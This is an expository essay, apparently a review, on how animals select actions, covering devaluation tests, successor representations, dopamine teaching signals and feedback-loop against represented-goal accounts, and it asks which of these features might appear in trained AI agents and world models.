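Even if the rats had no such experience, they didn't necessarily have a model of the world. *Reward Bases* describes a learner that stores a separate value for each type of reward and multiplies each by the body's present need for it. If the salt lever has a stored salt value of 1, and the weight on salt switches from −1 to +1 when the body runs short of salt, the lever's total value immediately switches too. This learner doesn't store any information about how one event leads to another.

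### Three learners in one maze

The devaluation test can tell learners that store only values from learners that store something about outcomes, but it can't show how those outcomes are stored. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes an intermediate design called the successor representation, which stores how much the learner expects to be in each future situation and works out the value afresh.

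A hypothetical rat stands at a junction. Turning left takes it through a striped corridor to a box of pellets worth 10, and turning right takes it through a grey corridor to a box of sugar water worth 4. The corridors themselves are worth nothing, and each extra step to a reward multiplies its value by 0.9.

A learner with stored values keeps two numbers at the junction: 9 for left (0.9 × 10) and 3.6 for right (0.9 × 4).

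The successor learner stores expected visits. For a left turn it holds 1 for the striped corridor, 0.9 for the pellet box and 0 for everywhere else. It keeps the worth of each place separately, and multiplies the two when it has to choose:

*value of an action = sum over places of (expected visits to the place) × (worth of the place now)*

A learner with a full model stores every link, such as "left leads to the striped corridor" and "the striped corridor leads to pellets", and follows the links forward each time it chooses. After training, all three learners value left at 9 and right at 3.6, so they all turn left.

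The rat then eats pellets in its home cage, falls ill, and tastes them again, so their value drops to 0. In a separate test, with the original values restored, the experimenter bypasses the junction and places the rat directly in each corridor, where it discovers that the two corridors have swapped destinations. In both cases, the rat has no chance to practise the choice at the junction before the test.

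| Learner | Pellets become worthless | Corridors swap destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | left 9, right 3.6: turns left (wrong) | left 9, right 3.6: turns left (wrong) |
| Successor representation | left 0, right 3.6: turns right | left 9, right 3.6: turns left (wrong) |
| Full model | left 0, right 3.6: turns right | left 3.6, right 9: turns right |

The successor learner fails the second test because it stored "left, then pellet box" as a single number. It updates that number only after it runs from the junction again, whatever it has learned inside the corridors. A rat that stops pressing for devalued pellets might therefore have either of the last two designs, and an experimenter has to change the route to find out which.

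People may have something of both. Carvalho and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Momennejad and colleagues in which people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes. They also review evidence that when rats run repeatedly in one direction along a track, the area where a "place cell" in the hippocampus fires shifts backwards, so the cell begins to fire before the rat reaches the original spot. A successor representation would produce this shift, because earlier places come to predict later ones.

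Replay makes the comparison harder. While an animal rests, its place cells can fire in the order of past journeys, and some theorists think this carries newly learned values back to earlier choices. After its illness, a rat could replay the journey from the junction to the pellets and so lower its stored value for turning left before the test began. It would then pass the test by using stored values when it chose, although it would have used a representation of the route earlier, during replay.

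Rats can connect things they learned at different times. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) first exposed rats to pairs of neutral cues, A followed by B and C followed by D. They then paired B with food. In the final test, rats with a working orbitofrontal cortex went to the food port more during A than during C, although A had never come with food. The researchers inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex of other rats just before the test, and those rats did not favor A over C, though they still responded to B. The orbitofrontal cortex, which encodes chosen juices in monkeys, therefore seems to help rats work out what a cue leads to. A successor learner could also make this connection, since it would have stored that B follows A and would only need to learn what B was worth.

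### Two ways for dopamine to teach

Researchers commonly equate habits with model-free control, whose stored values change through reward prediction errors. A reward prediction error is the reward an animal gets, plus the reward it now expects to follow, minus the reward it had predicted. If a rat predicts a reward of 6 and receives 10, with no more expected, the error is +4 and the stored value rises. The firing of many dopamine neurons closely matches this error. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) argue in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* that model-free theories explain much of this activity but are an incomplete account of how brains control action.

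Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig argued in *Habits without values* (2019) that habits need not involve value at all. In their model, an animal repeats an action in a situation because it has often performed that action there before. The strength of a habit, H, changes after each action by

*H ← H + α(a − H)*

where a is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for the others, and α is a learning rate. The term in brackets is an action prediction error, which measures how unexpected the action was. Suppose H for going left at a certain sound is 0.5 and α is 0.2. If the animal goes left, the error is 0.5 and H rises to 0.6. If it goes left again, the error is only 0.4 and H rises to 0.68. Reward does not appear in the rule. If the reward vanished, an ordinary stored value of 10 would fall to 8 after one more try at the same learning rate, while H would keep rising for as long as the animal kept going left.

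Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues found a dopamine signal that behaves like this error (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, 2025). Mice heard a burst of tones and had to go to one port if the tones were mostly low and another if they were mostly high. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. The rise got smaller as the mice learned the task, and changes in speed or turning did not account for most of the decline. The signal grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, so that the same movement followed an unfamiliar cue. It did not respond significantly to a reward that was larger or smaller than expected.

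The researchers then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice after certain sounds. Over the session, the mice became more likely to make that choice after those sounds. Releasing dopamine there when the outcome arrived had no such effect, and the mice did not come to prefer a place where they received the stimulation. The dopamine seems to have strengthened the link between sound and movement without making anything more rewarding.

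A system that only repeats its past actions cannot learn which port gives a reward. In simulations by Greenstreet and colleagues, a learner with only action prediction errors kept choosing at random, while a learner with both action and reward prediction errors learned faster than one with reward prediction errors alone. Reward first made the correct choice more common, and repetition then consolidated it. The mice followed the same course. Silencing cells in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but consistently disrupted choices once the mice were right more than about 65% of the time.

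This is strong evidence that one part of the striatum can learn by repetition. The claim that this learning produces habits in the strict sense rests on the models, which predict that such associations will persist after devaluation, and on earlier work linking this region to long-lasting responses. It is also unclear whether the result holds elsewhere in the striatum. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that movement-related dopamine throughout the striatum may carry action prediction errors, including in the dorsolateral part, where damage prevents habits in rats. But Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, recorded dopamine there while mice learned to turn a wheel in response to images. The signal resembled reward prediction errors and barely reflected the wheel movements.

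### Five failures to create habits in people

If practice turns outcome-based actions into habits, people who train for longer should respond less to devaluation. A 2009 study by Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty found this effect. In *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* (2018), de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce it. Two used tasks in which people learned to avoid something unpleasant, one used a reward-based task that tests for "slips of action", and two tried to replicate the 2009 result.

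The failures do not show that people lack habits. Laboratory training is short compared with years of driving the same route, and people in an experiment know they are being tested. Hardwick and colleagues found in 2019 that after the rules changed, people gave practised responses when they had to answer very quickly but could usually override them when they had more time. A devaluation test that leaves time to think may therefore miss a habit.

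The failures do weaken the case for using the test to measure habit strength. An animal or person may keep working for a devalued reward because the habit is strong or because outcome-based control is weak, and the behaviour looks the same either way. De Wit and colleagues make this point about people with compulsive disorders. Other researchers had often attributed these people's insensitivity to devaluation to excessive habits.

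Long practice does not always turn actions into habits in rats either. Kosaki and Dickinson showed in 2010 that rats trained for a long time with two actions and two different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation, while rats trained for as long with one action did not. The evidence for two kinds of control, which comes largely from lesion studies, is therefore stronger than the evidence that practice steadily shifts control from one to the other. It is also still unclear whether habit depends on stored values, repetition, or both.

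### How old is acting for an outcome?

Most devaluation experiments have used rats or mice, but monkeys and people also pass these tests. In 1997 Málková, Gaffan and Murray let macaques eat their fill of one food and then choose between objects that covered that food or another. The monkeys mostly chose objects that covered the other food, and damage to the amygdala disrupted this ability. Rodents and primates last shared an ancestor roughly 90 million years ago. Under Bennett's conditions, we can be fairly confident that the ability is at least that old, because members of both groups have it and seem to rely on related parts of the forebrain. Bennett places the simulation of outcomes in the first mammals, but tracing the ability back that far would require similar results from marsupials or egg-laying mammals.

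Some birds pass a comparable test. Clayton and Dickinson reported in 1999 that scrub jays that had hidden two kinds of food and then eaten plenty of one searched more where they had hidden the other. The ability could date back to the last common ancestor of birds and mammals, about 320 million years ago, but jays and rats might also have evolved it separately, since their forebrains have diverged a great deal.

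Comparable experiments on fish, amphibians and reptiles are scarce, so the lamprey, which helps date the basal ganglia, does not help date the ability to act for an outcome. A simple positive result would not be enough to show that an animal has this ability. Mizunami and colleagues reported in 2019 that crickets trained to associate an odour with water responded less to the odour once they had drunk their fill, and that this effect disappeared after longer training. But thirst might have acted directly on the response, as hunger does on a zebrafish's avoidance of small dots. To date the ability further back, researchers would need to test fish and reptiles with two actions that earn different foods, so that a general loss of appetite could not explain which action the animal gave up.

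## Can an animal pursue a goal that it does not represent?

An animal can reliably reach an end state that it does not represent, as the amphioxus does when it swims out of a shadow. Researchers disagree about how much behaviour works this way. Some think feedback and competition between actions explain nearly all behaviour, perhaps even in people. Others think detours, planning and action towards absent things require an animal to represent the outcome it is pursuing.

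### Four arguments from feedback and competition

Cisek's argument starts from what an animal has to do to stay alive:

1. An animal has to keep itself in certain states, such as being fed and uneaten, and counteract whatever pushes it out of them.
2. A feedback loop that runs through the environment can correct these disturbances, whether they come from outside or from within.
3. Such a loop needs only an impetus and an action that tends to remove it.

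So "goal-directed" feeding need not involve anything that "stimulus-driven" fleeing lacks. Cisek describes the desirable state as an attractor, a range of states towards which the animal and its surroundings together tend to move. In Cisek and Pastor-Bernier's account of choice, each goal is also an attractor, like the bottom of a valley, and the animal makes a decision when it is on the ridge between two valleys. If a goal is only an attractor, nobody could find it by examining the brain alone, because half of the loop lies outside the animal.

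The premises are hard to dispute, but they show only that a loop can produce such behaviour. A particular animal's loop could also include a memory or a prediction.

The control theorist William Powers also explained behaviour as feedback, but came to nearly the opposite conclusion about goals. In a 1973 article, which Powers (1989) reprinted in *Living Control Systems*, he pointed out that a trained rat presses a lever with different movements each time. If it is to the left of the lever, it moves right. If its paw is beside the lever, it lifts the paw, and if the paw is already on the lever, it pushes down. The movements vary in just the way needed to keep the result the same. Behaviourists attributed this to background cues that adjusted each movement. Powers replied that nobody had ever identified all these cues, that they would have to act with great precision through muscles that tire,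 and that they could not explain success in a new situation. He concluded that the rat senses the result, compares it with an inner "reference signal" that specifies the desired state, and acts to reduce the difference. A simple version is

*output = G × (reference − sensed quantity)*

*sensed quantity = output + disturbance*

where G is the strength of the correction. Powers proposed finding out what a system controls by pushing on it. Suppose a soldier is standing at attention, and a sideways force that would lift a limp arm to 30° moves the soldier's arm by only 1°. With the reference at 0°, the equations give an angle of 30°/(1 + G), so G must be 29. An observer can try this with one quantity after another and look for those that move much less than physics alone would predict.

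The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued from robots he had built that coherent behaviour does not require a represented goal. According to Müller's *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (2007), Brooks's robot Allen had one layer that kept it from hitting objects, another that made it wander and a third that made it explore distant places. Each layer linked perception directly to action. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Brooks described such a robot as a collection of competing behaviours with "no central purposeful locus of control". He argued that its behaviour looks coherent even though nothing inside it represents a goal, and concluded that the observer attributes the goal to it.

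*Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes Brooks's later explanation that he ruled out explicit representations of goals but allowed partial models of the world. Müller adds that the states of Allen's logic gates depend on the world, so one could say they represent it, at least in the weak sense. Allen shows that a robot can wander and explore without representing a goal, but it was never tested on a task like abandoning a lever because the food it delivered had gone bad.

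David McFarland's argument in *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* concerns the costs of competing activities. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An animal has several needs at once, and time spent on one is time lost for the others.
2. Natural selection favours animals that keep weighing these costs and benefits, and that switch activity when the balance changes.
3. An animal guided by a represented goal would stick to that goal until it had achieved it, which is usually worse.
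4. So we should expect animals to trade off activities, not to be guided by represented goals.

Eating and drinking illustrate the second and third premises. Suppose an animal has a hunger of 6 and a thirst of 5, a minute of eating or drinking removes one unit, and the harm from each shortage is its square. If the animal eats until it is full, after six minutes it has a hunger of 0 and a thirst of 5, for a harm of 25. If it spends three minutes on each, it has a hunger of 3 and a thirst of 2, for a harm of 9 + 4 = 13. Walking between food and water takes time, so the animal should alternate in fairly long bouts. An Open University teaching film takes this approach to choosing between food and drink, then shows how a network of neurons could determine when a rat eats or drinks.

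The third premise is the weak one, because an animal can represent food as an outcome and still leave it when thirst becomes more pressing, as a model-based learner would. McFarland's argument therefore counts against goals that an animal keeps pursuing despite more pressing needs, but not against represented goals.

According to *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022), McFarland also made the more radical claim that even human behaviour is not really goal-directed, and that natural selection has deluded us into thinking it is. Okasha thinks McFarland claimed this because he did not believe in mental representation at all, since he saw no way to reconcile talk of beliefs and desires with neuroscience. That is harder to maintain now that researchers have found brain damage that makes rats insensitive to an outcome's value but leaves them able to press the lever.

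### Is a set point already a represented goal?

Powers called the reference signal "a model inside the behaving system". If such a signal counts as a represented goal, so does the setting on a thermostat. Many loops that appear to work without represented goals might then contain very simple represented goals.

Whether a control loop represents its goal depends on how the loop is built. A thermostat has a separate part that holds the desired temperature, but no part of the amphioxus's escape circuit holds a desired level of light. Cisek's account of early feeding is ambiguous about whether the animal represents its goal. In his account, the central step of the loop is to evaluate the animal's nutrient state against a range of desirable states, but he also maintains that the conditions for an action need not involve an explicit comparison.

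Powers's push test reveals a loop's "reference level", the value at which it stops correcting, but does not show whether a separate signal sets that level. Changing the target while the rest of the loop stays the same gives better evidence. Powers imagined ordering the soldier to point at a passing helicopter. The arm would still resist a brief push, but its resting position would move with the helicopter. He inferred that a second loop, which controls the angle between the arm and the line of sight, was adjusting the reference signal of the first.

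A set point is still a very limited kind of goal. It specifies a value for something the system is sensing now, so it cannot guide the system when the sensor receives nothing. It also does not indicate which of two untried actions would help.

Philosophers have met related problems in trying to define goals by behaviour alone. One common criterion, which *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* calls "equifinality", is that a system reaches the same result from different starting conditions. A marble in a bowl meets it, since it always comes to rest at the bottom. (It fails Powers's test, because physics already predicts its return.) Okasha describes two more difficulties:

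- **The goal may not exist.** A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up. There is then no stream for a feedback loop to run through, but we would still say that the salmon was trying to reach it.
- **Behaviour may fit several goals.** Plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. They respond mainly to light, but what they gain is probably something that goes with light, such as safety from predators. Watching them does not settle which of these is the goal.

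Okasha concludes that goal-directed processes probably have something real in common only if each involves an inner representation of its end state. Otherwise, we may group them together just because they look purposeful to us, a worry that also applies to AI agents.

### A forager that follows a signal

A simple example shows what a loop can do without a represented goal. A forager in an open field senses food by a signal equal to 1 divided by its distance from the food in metres. Its drive to approach is

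*drive = hunger × food signal*

The animal always steps in the direction that increases its drive fastest, and stops when no step would increase it. If its hunger is 0.8, its drive is 0.08 at 10 metres from the food, 0.4 at 2 metres and 0.8 at 1 metre, so it will reach the food from any starting point in the field. If it is full, its hunger is 0 and it ignores the food. An observer would say that its goal was to eat.

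Now suppose that an experimenter changes the field in one of three ways:

- **Hide the food.** While the forager watches, the experimenter puts a sealed lid over the food. The signal drops to 0 and so does the drive, so the forager stops. A forager that represents the food and its location walks on and lifts the lid.
- **Block the path.** The experimenter puts up a wire fence 4 metres wide, with its midpoint 2 metres in front of the food. The signal passes through the wire, so the first forager walks up to the middle of the fence, where its drive is 0.4. To get round, it would have to pass one end, which is 2.83 metres from the food and where its drive would be only 0.28. Every step sideways lowers the drive, so it stays where it is. The second forager compares routes and walks round, although this takes it farther from the food at first.
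- **Remove the cue.** The forager has often fed at this spot, but today fog blocks the signal. The first forager has nothing to follow. The second goes to the place where it expects food.

To get round the fence, the second forager has to represent its goal and also know where its movements will take it. It does worse than the first forager if somebody moves the food while it is looking away, because it goes to the old place while the first follows the signal to the new one.

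These tests are also less decisive than they seem, because a designer could make the first forager pass each one without having it represent the food as an outcome. The designer could make it keep walking for a minute after the signal disappears, follow any barrier it bumps into, and learn to approach landmarks near which it has often fed.

Hunting spiders of the genus *Portia* may pursue a goal that they do not represent. They make long detours to reach prey, often losing sight of it on the way, and seem to scan the terrain before they set off, as if planning a route. Okasha, drawing on work by Barrett, reports experiments in which the spiders chose their direction at each moment by whether horizontal lines were in view. This rule explains how a spider finds its way, but something must also keep it moving once the prey is out of sight. That could be a representation of the prey or just a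 lingering readiness to hunt.

A successful detour is therefore weak evidence of a represented goal, especially in surroundings like those where the animal evolved or learned. It is stronger evidence when the situation is new and no simple rule would have produced the same path. Even then, we would need a devaluation test to show that the animal chose the route to get what was at the end.

### Starting from the goal

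O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) argue in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* that the brain first adopts a goal, which then organises the selection of actions, and that accounts built on competing actions get this order wrong. They define a goal as a representation that links an outcome that matters, a way of perceiving progress towards it, and a plan. Hunger can lead someone to adopt the goal of eating, but it is not itself a goal in this sense, since a hungry person may also carry on with something else.

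O'Reilly and colleagues divide mental life into two phases. While selecting a goal, the brain weighs pros and cons carefully. Once it has committed to a goal, progress towards that goal releases dopamine and largely determines what seems worth doing. They give the example of people who choose a film carefully and then watch it to the end even though it is bad.

One argument for representing goals is that working backwards from a goal takes less computation than working forwards from every available action. Suppose there are five possible actions at each of eight steps. Working forwards means considering 5⁸ = 390,625 sequences. If only two actions could lead to the state needed at each step, working backwards means considering 2⁸ = 256. The size of the reduction depends on how many actions lead to each state. Working backwards is possible only if the brain represents the outcome it starts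 from.

This is a good reason for a brain that plans many steps ahead to represent goals, but it doesn't show that most behaviour involves such planning. The observations that prompted the theory are about people, and several come from O'Reilly's own life, such as being unable to stop tidying up a child's Lego. O'Reilly and colleagues also built a working computer model, which shows that the mechanism is possible but not that brains use it. They accept that some behaviour is not goal-driven.

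Persistence alone is not evidence for their view either, because the cylinder-collecting robot's "busy" signal also kept it going with an action once it had started. An animal's behaviour when progress stalls would be more telling. O'Reilly and colleagues think people are much more likely to change their plan than to abandon their goal. If an animal's usual way of getting something stops working and it switches to another way of getting the same thing, a busy signal cannot explain the switch, because the signal favours an action rather than an outcome.

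### Predicting which actions will become possible

Pezzulo and Cisek (2016), in *Navigating the Affordance Landscape*, suggest how represented goals could have grown out of competition between actions. In their account, an animal is still choosing among the affordances in front of it, but its choice also depends on which new affordances it expects each action to create. One way to write the idea is

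*worth of an action = immediate payoff − effort + (chance of opening a new action) × (worth of that new action)*

Suppose a monkey can pull down a branch to bring a fruit within reach. The fruit is worth 10 and reaching for it takes an effort of 1, so reaching is worth 9. Pulling the branch yields no food, takes an effort of 1 and has an 80% chance of bringing the fruit within reach, so it is worth 0 − 1 + 0.8 × 9 = 6.2. The monkey should therefore pull the branch rather than eat a nearby leaf worth 2. The same calculation can give a value to walking to the tree, because that makes it possible to pull the branch. Repeated over enough steps, it can lead the monkey to act for something far away.

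The proposal explains how an old mechanism could serve distant goals without a separate planning system. Actions compete as before, and only the source of the bias is new. Cisek adds that the cerebellum, which helps predict the consequences of movements, has recently expanded most in the regions connected with the prefrontal cortex. This fits the proposal, but we can't tell from a region's size what it predicts.

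The proposal doesn't settle whether the monkey represents a goal, because that depends on where the 9 comes from. It could be a value the monkey stored after pulling down many branches and eating the fruit. Or the monkey could predict that it can reach this fruit, and work out what the fruit is worth to it now. It would represent the outcome only in the second case. A devaluation test could distinguish the two. So the proposal is better understood as an account of how represented goals might have evolved than as an alternative to them.

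### From feedback loops to lasting goals

Asking what guides a particular behaviour is more useful than asking whether an animal "has goals", which hides these differences. The evidence suggests at least four grades of guidance.

| Grade | What guides the action | What changes it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A present cue, often combined with a present need | Removing the cue or the need | An amphioxus swimming out of a shadow |
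| Stored value | A value learned from past rewards | New experience of the action and its results | A rat pressing for spoiled food after long training |
| Represented outcome | A link from the action to a particular outcome, valued now | Making the outcome unappealing | A rat that stops pressing after its food is spoiled elsewhere |
| Goal held across contexts | An outcome that the animal keeps pursuing as cues, needs and means change | Achieving the goal or giving it up | A person packing for next week's trip |

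The first example is the best supported, because researchers have traced the circuit. A set point also belongs in this grade, since it works only on what the system is sensing. The starved zebrafish that avoided small dots less often than fed ones fit here too, though nobody has ruled out that they have something more.

The second grade is less certain, because long-trained rats might just be repeating a familiar action. The third rests on stronger evidence, particularly the experiments with two actions and two foods. Okasha objects to one of the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's requirements for this kind of action, that the animal must be able to learn how its action causes the outcome. He thinks an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without this ability. If he is right, some animals that fail the contingency test may still represent outcomes.

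Learned reactions do not fit neatly into any grade. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* gives the example of dogs that salivate at a bell because it predicts food, not because they have learned that salivating gets them anything. The salt-starved rats are harder to classify. They seem to have represented salt but not to have nibbled the lever in order to get it, which puts them between the second and third grades.

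The grades apply to behaviours, not to whole animals. The same rat can press a lever to get food early in training and from habit later. Impressive behaviour may also belong in a low grade. Piping plovers act as if they have a broken wing when a predator comes near their young, and adjust the display closely to the predator's position and movements. Carolyn Ristau argued that the best explanation is that the bird wants to lead the predator away. But a feedback loop could also make these adjustments while the predator is in view, so their precision alone does not place the display above the first grade.

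The fourth grade has the least evidence in animals other than humans. Cisek suggests that some animals came to learn about their surroundings even when they were not hungry. That would give an animal knowledge it could use later, but not a goal that lasted in the meantime. Scrub jays come closer, because they delay hiding food when other birds are watching and choose places out of the others' sight, as if acting for a meal they will want later. However, a jay could inherit or learn a tendency to hide food in private without representing that meal. To rule this out, experimenters would have to change what the jay will need later, along with the usual cues and hiding places, and see whether the jay changed what it stored before it could learn from the results.

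## Which features of animal action selection should appear in trained agents?

A feature of animal action selection should reappear in trained agents if the problem of choosing actions produced it and training poses the same problem. If it came from the materials evolution happened to have, like the backward-facing cells of the vertebrate retina, there is little reason to expect it. Prescott (2007), in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space?*, borrows two terms from the philosopher Daniel Dennett for features of the first kind. A forced move is an outcome that a task demands. A good trick is a robust, fairly general solution to a common problem, though other solutions may exist.

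Jellyfish suggest that not every animal needs a specialised action selector. In *Aurelia aurita*, one nerve net drives the pulses of the swimming bell and another controls feeding. The two nets have few connections between them, though activity in the feeding net can inhibit the swimming rhythm or speed it up. *Aglantha digitale* uses the same giant nerve fibres for slow swimming and fast escape, with a different kind of electrical impulse for each. Prescott finds no part of its nervous system that specialises in choosing between the two behaviours.

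Flatworms, which have a left and a right side, do depend on a central brain. When food touches the rear edge of *Notoplana*, the worm turns, grasps the food with its front edge and passes it to its mouth. After researchers removed the brain, worms moved the food straight to the mouth along the underside of the body, and kept doing so when the gut was full. Koopowitz and Keenan proposed in 1982 that brains first evolved to stop an animal's two sides from working against each other. Prescott and a colleague found the same problem in a robot that followed its own trail using a sensor arm on each side. When both arms were active, their conflicting signals pushed the robot off course, so it needed a part that gave one side control.

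Prescott concludes that a central selector may have been a forced move for bilaterally symmetrical animals. Simple flatworm brains vary so much that they may have evolved several times, as one would expect of a forced move. But some of the more agile jellyfish, which lack this symmetry, also have nerve cells concentrated in rings. The need for fast, well-directed movement may therefore explain part of the trend toward centralization.

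### How trained networks differ from evolved brains

Four differences affect which of these pressures carry over to AI:

- Evolution modifies brains that have to keep working in every generation. Gradient descent usually adjusts all of a network's parameters together, and no intermediate version has to survive.
- An animal controls many muscles at once. A language model outputs one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.
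- An animal acts from the start of its life. A language model first learns to predict text that it did not choose, and developers train it to act later.
- An animal has to keep itself fed and unhurt. A network has no bodily needs, and nothing inside it runs down as it works.

The second and third differences don't apply to every learned agent. Some robot controllers, for example, learn by acting from the beginning and set several motors at once.

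### Which pressures does training supply?

Competition among options is a forced move wherever an agent can take only one of several actions. Designers usually build this competition into a network's output. The network gives each action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*probability of an action = e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all actions)*

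With two actions, scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%. If training raises the first score to 3, the probabilities become 88% and 12%, so the second action becomes less likely although its score has not changed.

Trained agents have less need than vertebrates for a separate selector deeper in the network. In vertebrates, it saves wiring and makes behaviours easier to modify. Both advantages matter less in trained agents because designers fix the network's connections before training, and gradient descent can adjust a behaviour and the choice between behaviours together.

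Networks may still learn something like the brain's gates. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory* (Traylor, Merullo and colleagues, 2024) describes a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained to keep track of two stored symbols. Each step included an instruction to store the new symbol or ignore it. The network learned one operation that controlled which symbols it could later retrieve and another that retrieved the right one, although nobody had built in either. The researchers then trained 20 more networks from different random starting points. Five answered every test question correctly. The other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%, although many of them failed the tests for gating. Gating therefore seems useful for this task but not necessary. Because these gates control memory, they are only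 indirect evidence about how agents choose actions.

Animals need a common scale because hunger and fear compete for control of the same muscles. Trained agents have one by design, since softmax compares scores on a single scale and reinforcement learning reduces success to a single number. But these scores may not measure the same thing as salience. A language model learning to predict text gives a token a high score if it is likely to come next, whether or not saying it would be useful. The network also needs a common scale only at its output, and could produce those scores without computing a bid for each kind of behaviour.

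Persistence is useful when switching wastes time or when a half-finished action is worth nothing. Training favors persistence if the tasks have these properties. To persist, the agent needs information that carries over from one step to the next. A language model can use its own earlier output, which remains part of its input.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that doing well on some tasks requires a memory that distinguishes situations that look the same. Suppose a fish looking at a rock has to bet on whether a predator will emerge. The chance is 90% if the fish saw one hide there and 10% if it didn't. Both cases are equally common and look the same now. A fish that remembers what it saw can win 90% of its bets, while a fish that treats the two cases alike wins only 50% on average, however it bets.

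By the same reasoning, if the best choice depends on a lasting condition that the agent can't currently see, the agent has to keep track of that condition. Nayebi compares the internal variables that do this to moods, but only in function. The proof covers only distinctions that the tasks test, so it does not imply that every capable agent has a counterpart of hunger or fear.

There is less reason to expect layered control in trained agents. Rats that have lost their whole cortex still eat, drink and groom, because the older circuits work without it. We would expect this if the brain evolved by adding to parts that already worked. But the layers of a neural network are successive steps in one computation, and removing the later ones does not normally leave a simpler agent that works. Training can also happen in stages, first on text and then on actions, but the second stage usually changes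 the same parameters instead of adding a new controller.

Some of the layering in brains also reflects how slow nerves are. Most fish have giant neurons called Mauthner cells, which help trigger escape. Removing them affects the escape movement only mildly, so Eaton and colleagues argued in 1995 that their main role is to suppress competing movements before they can interfere with the escape. A network that takes the same amount of time for every decision doesn't need a fast override.

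Innate drives are the least likely of the five features to appear through training alone. An animal that had to learn by trial and error to avoid starvation would die before it could use what it learned. A language model faces no such danger during training because it has no internal supply to maintain. A robot that had to recharge itself would need to track its battery level, but it could learn to do so without an innate drive.

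### Do built-in reflexes help a network?

Designers can also add animal-like features by hand. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, tested this with two simulated e-pucks, small wheeled robots, that had to find a patch of food. They could detect the patch only when on top of it, and each could send a one-bit signal whose direction the other could sense. A network controlled each robot. Artificial evolution, not gradient descent, set the network's parameters over 150 generations and rewarded only the share of time the robots spent on the food.

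In some versions the network controlled the wheels directly. In others, a model of the basal ganglia chose between the network and two innate behaviours, exploration and obstacle avoidance. The model weighed the network's bid together with obstacles and simulated hunger and fear.

| Controller | Share of time on food |
|---|---|
| Network alone (average of three runs) | 0.587 |
| Selector with evolved priorities (average of three runs) | 0.362 |
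| Selector with hand-set priorities and an extra feeding reflex (one run) | 0.336 |
| Selector with hand-set priorities (one run) | 0.257 |

The selector did provide persistence. In a separate test with two equally matched options and noisy input, it switched twice in 1,000 steps, while a rule that took the larger bid switched 500 times. The trouble seems to have come from the reflexes. The avoidance reflex treated the other robot as an obstacle, even on the food, where the two needed to be together. With hand-set priorities, the innate behaviours also took control about a third of the time, mostly away from the food, and disrupted the network's search. When the priorities could evolve, avoidance became weaker in all three runs.

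This result is evidence against giving a learned agent reflexes designed for a different task. Montes-Gonzalez did not test a selector that chose among several learned behaviours, so the result is not evidence against selectors in general. It fits the suggestion in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* that the hardest part of understanding agency may be how competing objectives work together, rather than what each module does.

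Repeated runs also help distinguish a forced move from an accident, which is hard to do in animals because we can't rerun their evolution. The three networks without a selector scored almost the same, but one signalled when on food, one signalled almost constantly when off food, and one never signalled. Signalling was therefore not a forced move. When Montes-Gonzalez gave the robots a compass that pointed to the food, signalling disappeared and the score rose to 0.928. Three runs are too few to estimate how often each solution would appear.

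### Learning to act before learning to speak

In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026), Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, including Cisek, argue that the order of learning matters. A world model, in their sense, captures the hidden state of the surroundings and how actions change it. Animals build theirs by acting, and humans later attach words to what they have learned. A child who has handled cups already knows something about how they break when it learns the word "fragile". Developers of many robot systems instead start from a language model and then add vision and movement.

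They also argue that animal brains start with some activity and needs already in place. The hippocampus, for example, can be spontaneously active before an animal has any experience of navigating, and movement then aligns that activity with the animal's surroundings. Animals also have needs from the start, so their own bodies determine whether an outcome is good or bad. In current AI, by contrast, designers usually impose goals later.

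Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows which of these features are essential. For example, passive and active learning might lead to similar representations of space, and engineers might be able to discard much of the biological detail once they understand the principles. The comparison is good evidence that animals and current AI learn in different orders, but much weaker evidence that a system that starts with language can't end up with an equally useful world model.

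### Must a capable agent model its world?

A mathematical result suggests that a capable enough agent must have some kind of world model, however it learned. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) responds to Brooks's argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't require a world model. It considers an agent that receives a goal as an input, such as "reach the gap, then the weed bed". The agent can see the full state of its environment, which has finitely many states and fixed rules, and can get from any state to any other.

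If such an agent does well enough at sequences of goals, an observer can provably work out the rules of the environment from the agent's choices alone. Suppose an agent may push a branch ten times, and each push has a 70% chance of bringing down a fruit. The observer offers it two goals: choose left and get at most *k* fruits, or choose right and get more than *k*. For *k* = 6, the chance of success is 35% on the left and 65% on the right, so a perfect agent goes right. For *k* = 7, it is 62% on the left and 38% on the right, so the agent goes left. From this switch, the observer can infer that each push has about a 70% chance of bringing down a fruit.

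Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate, δ. For every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability *P* is then at most

*√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]*

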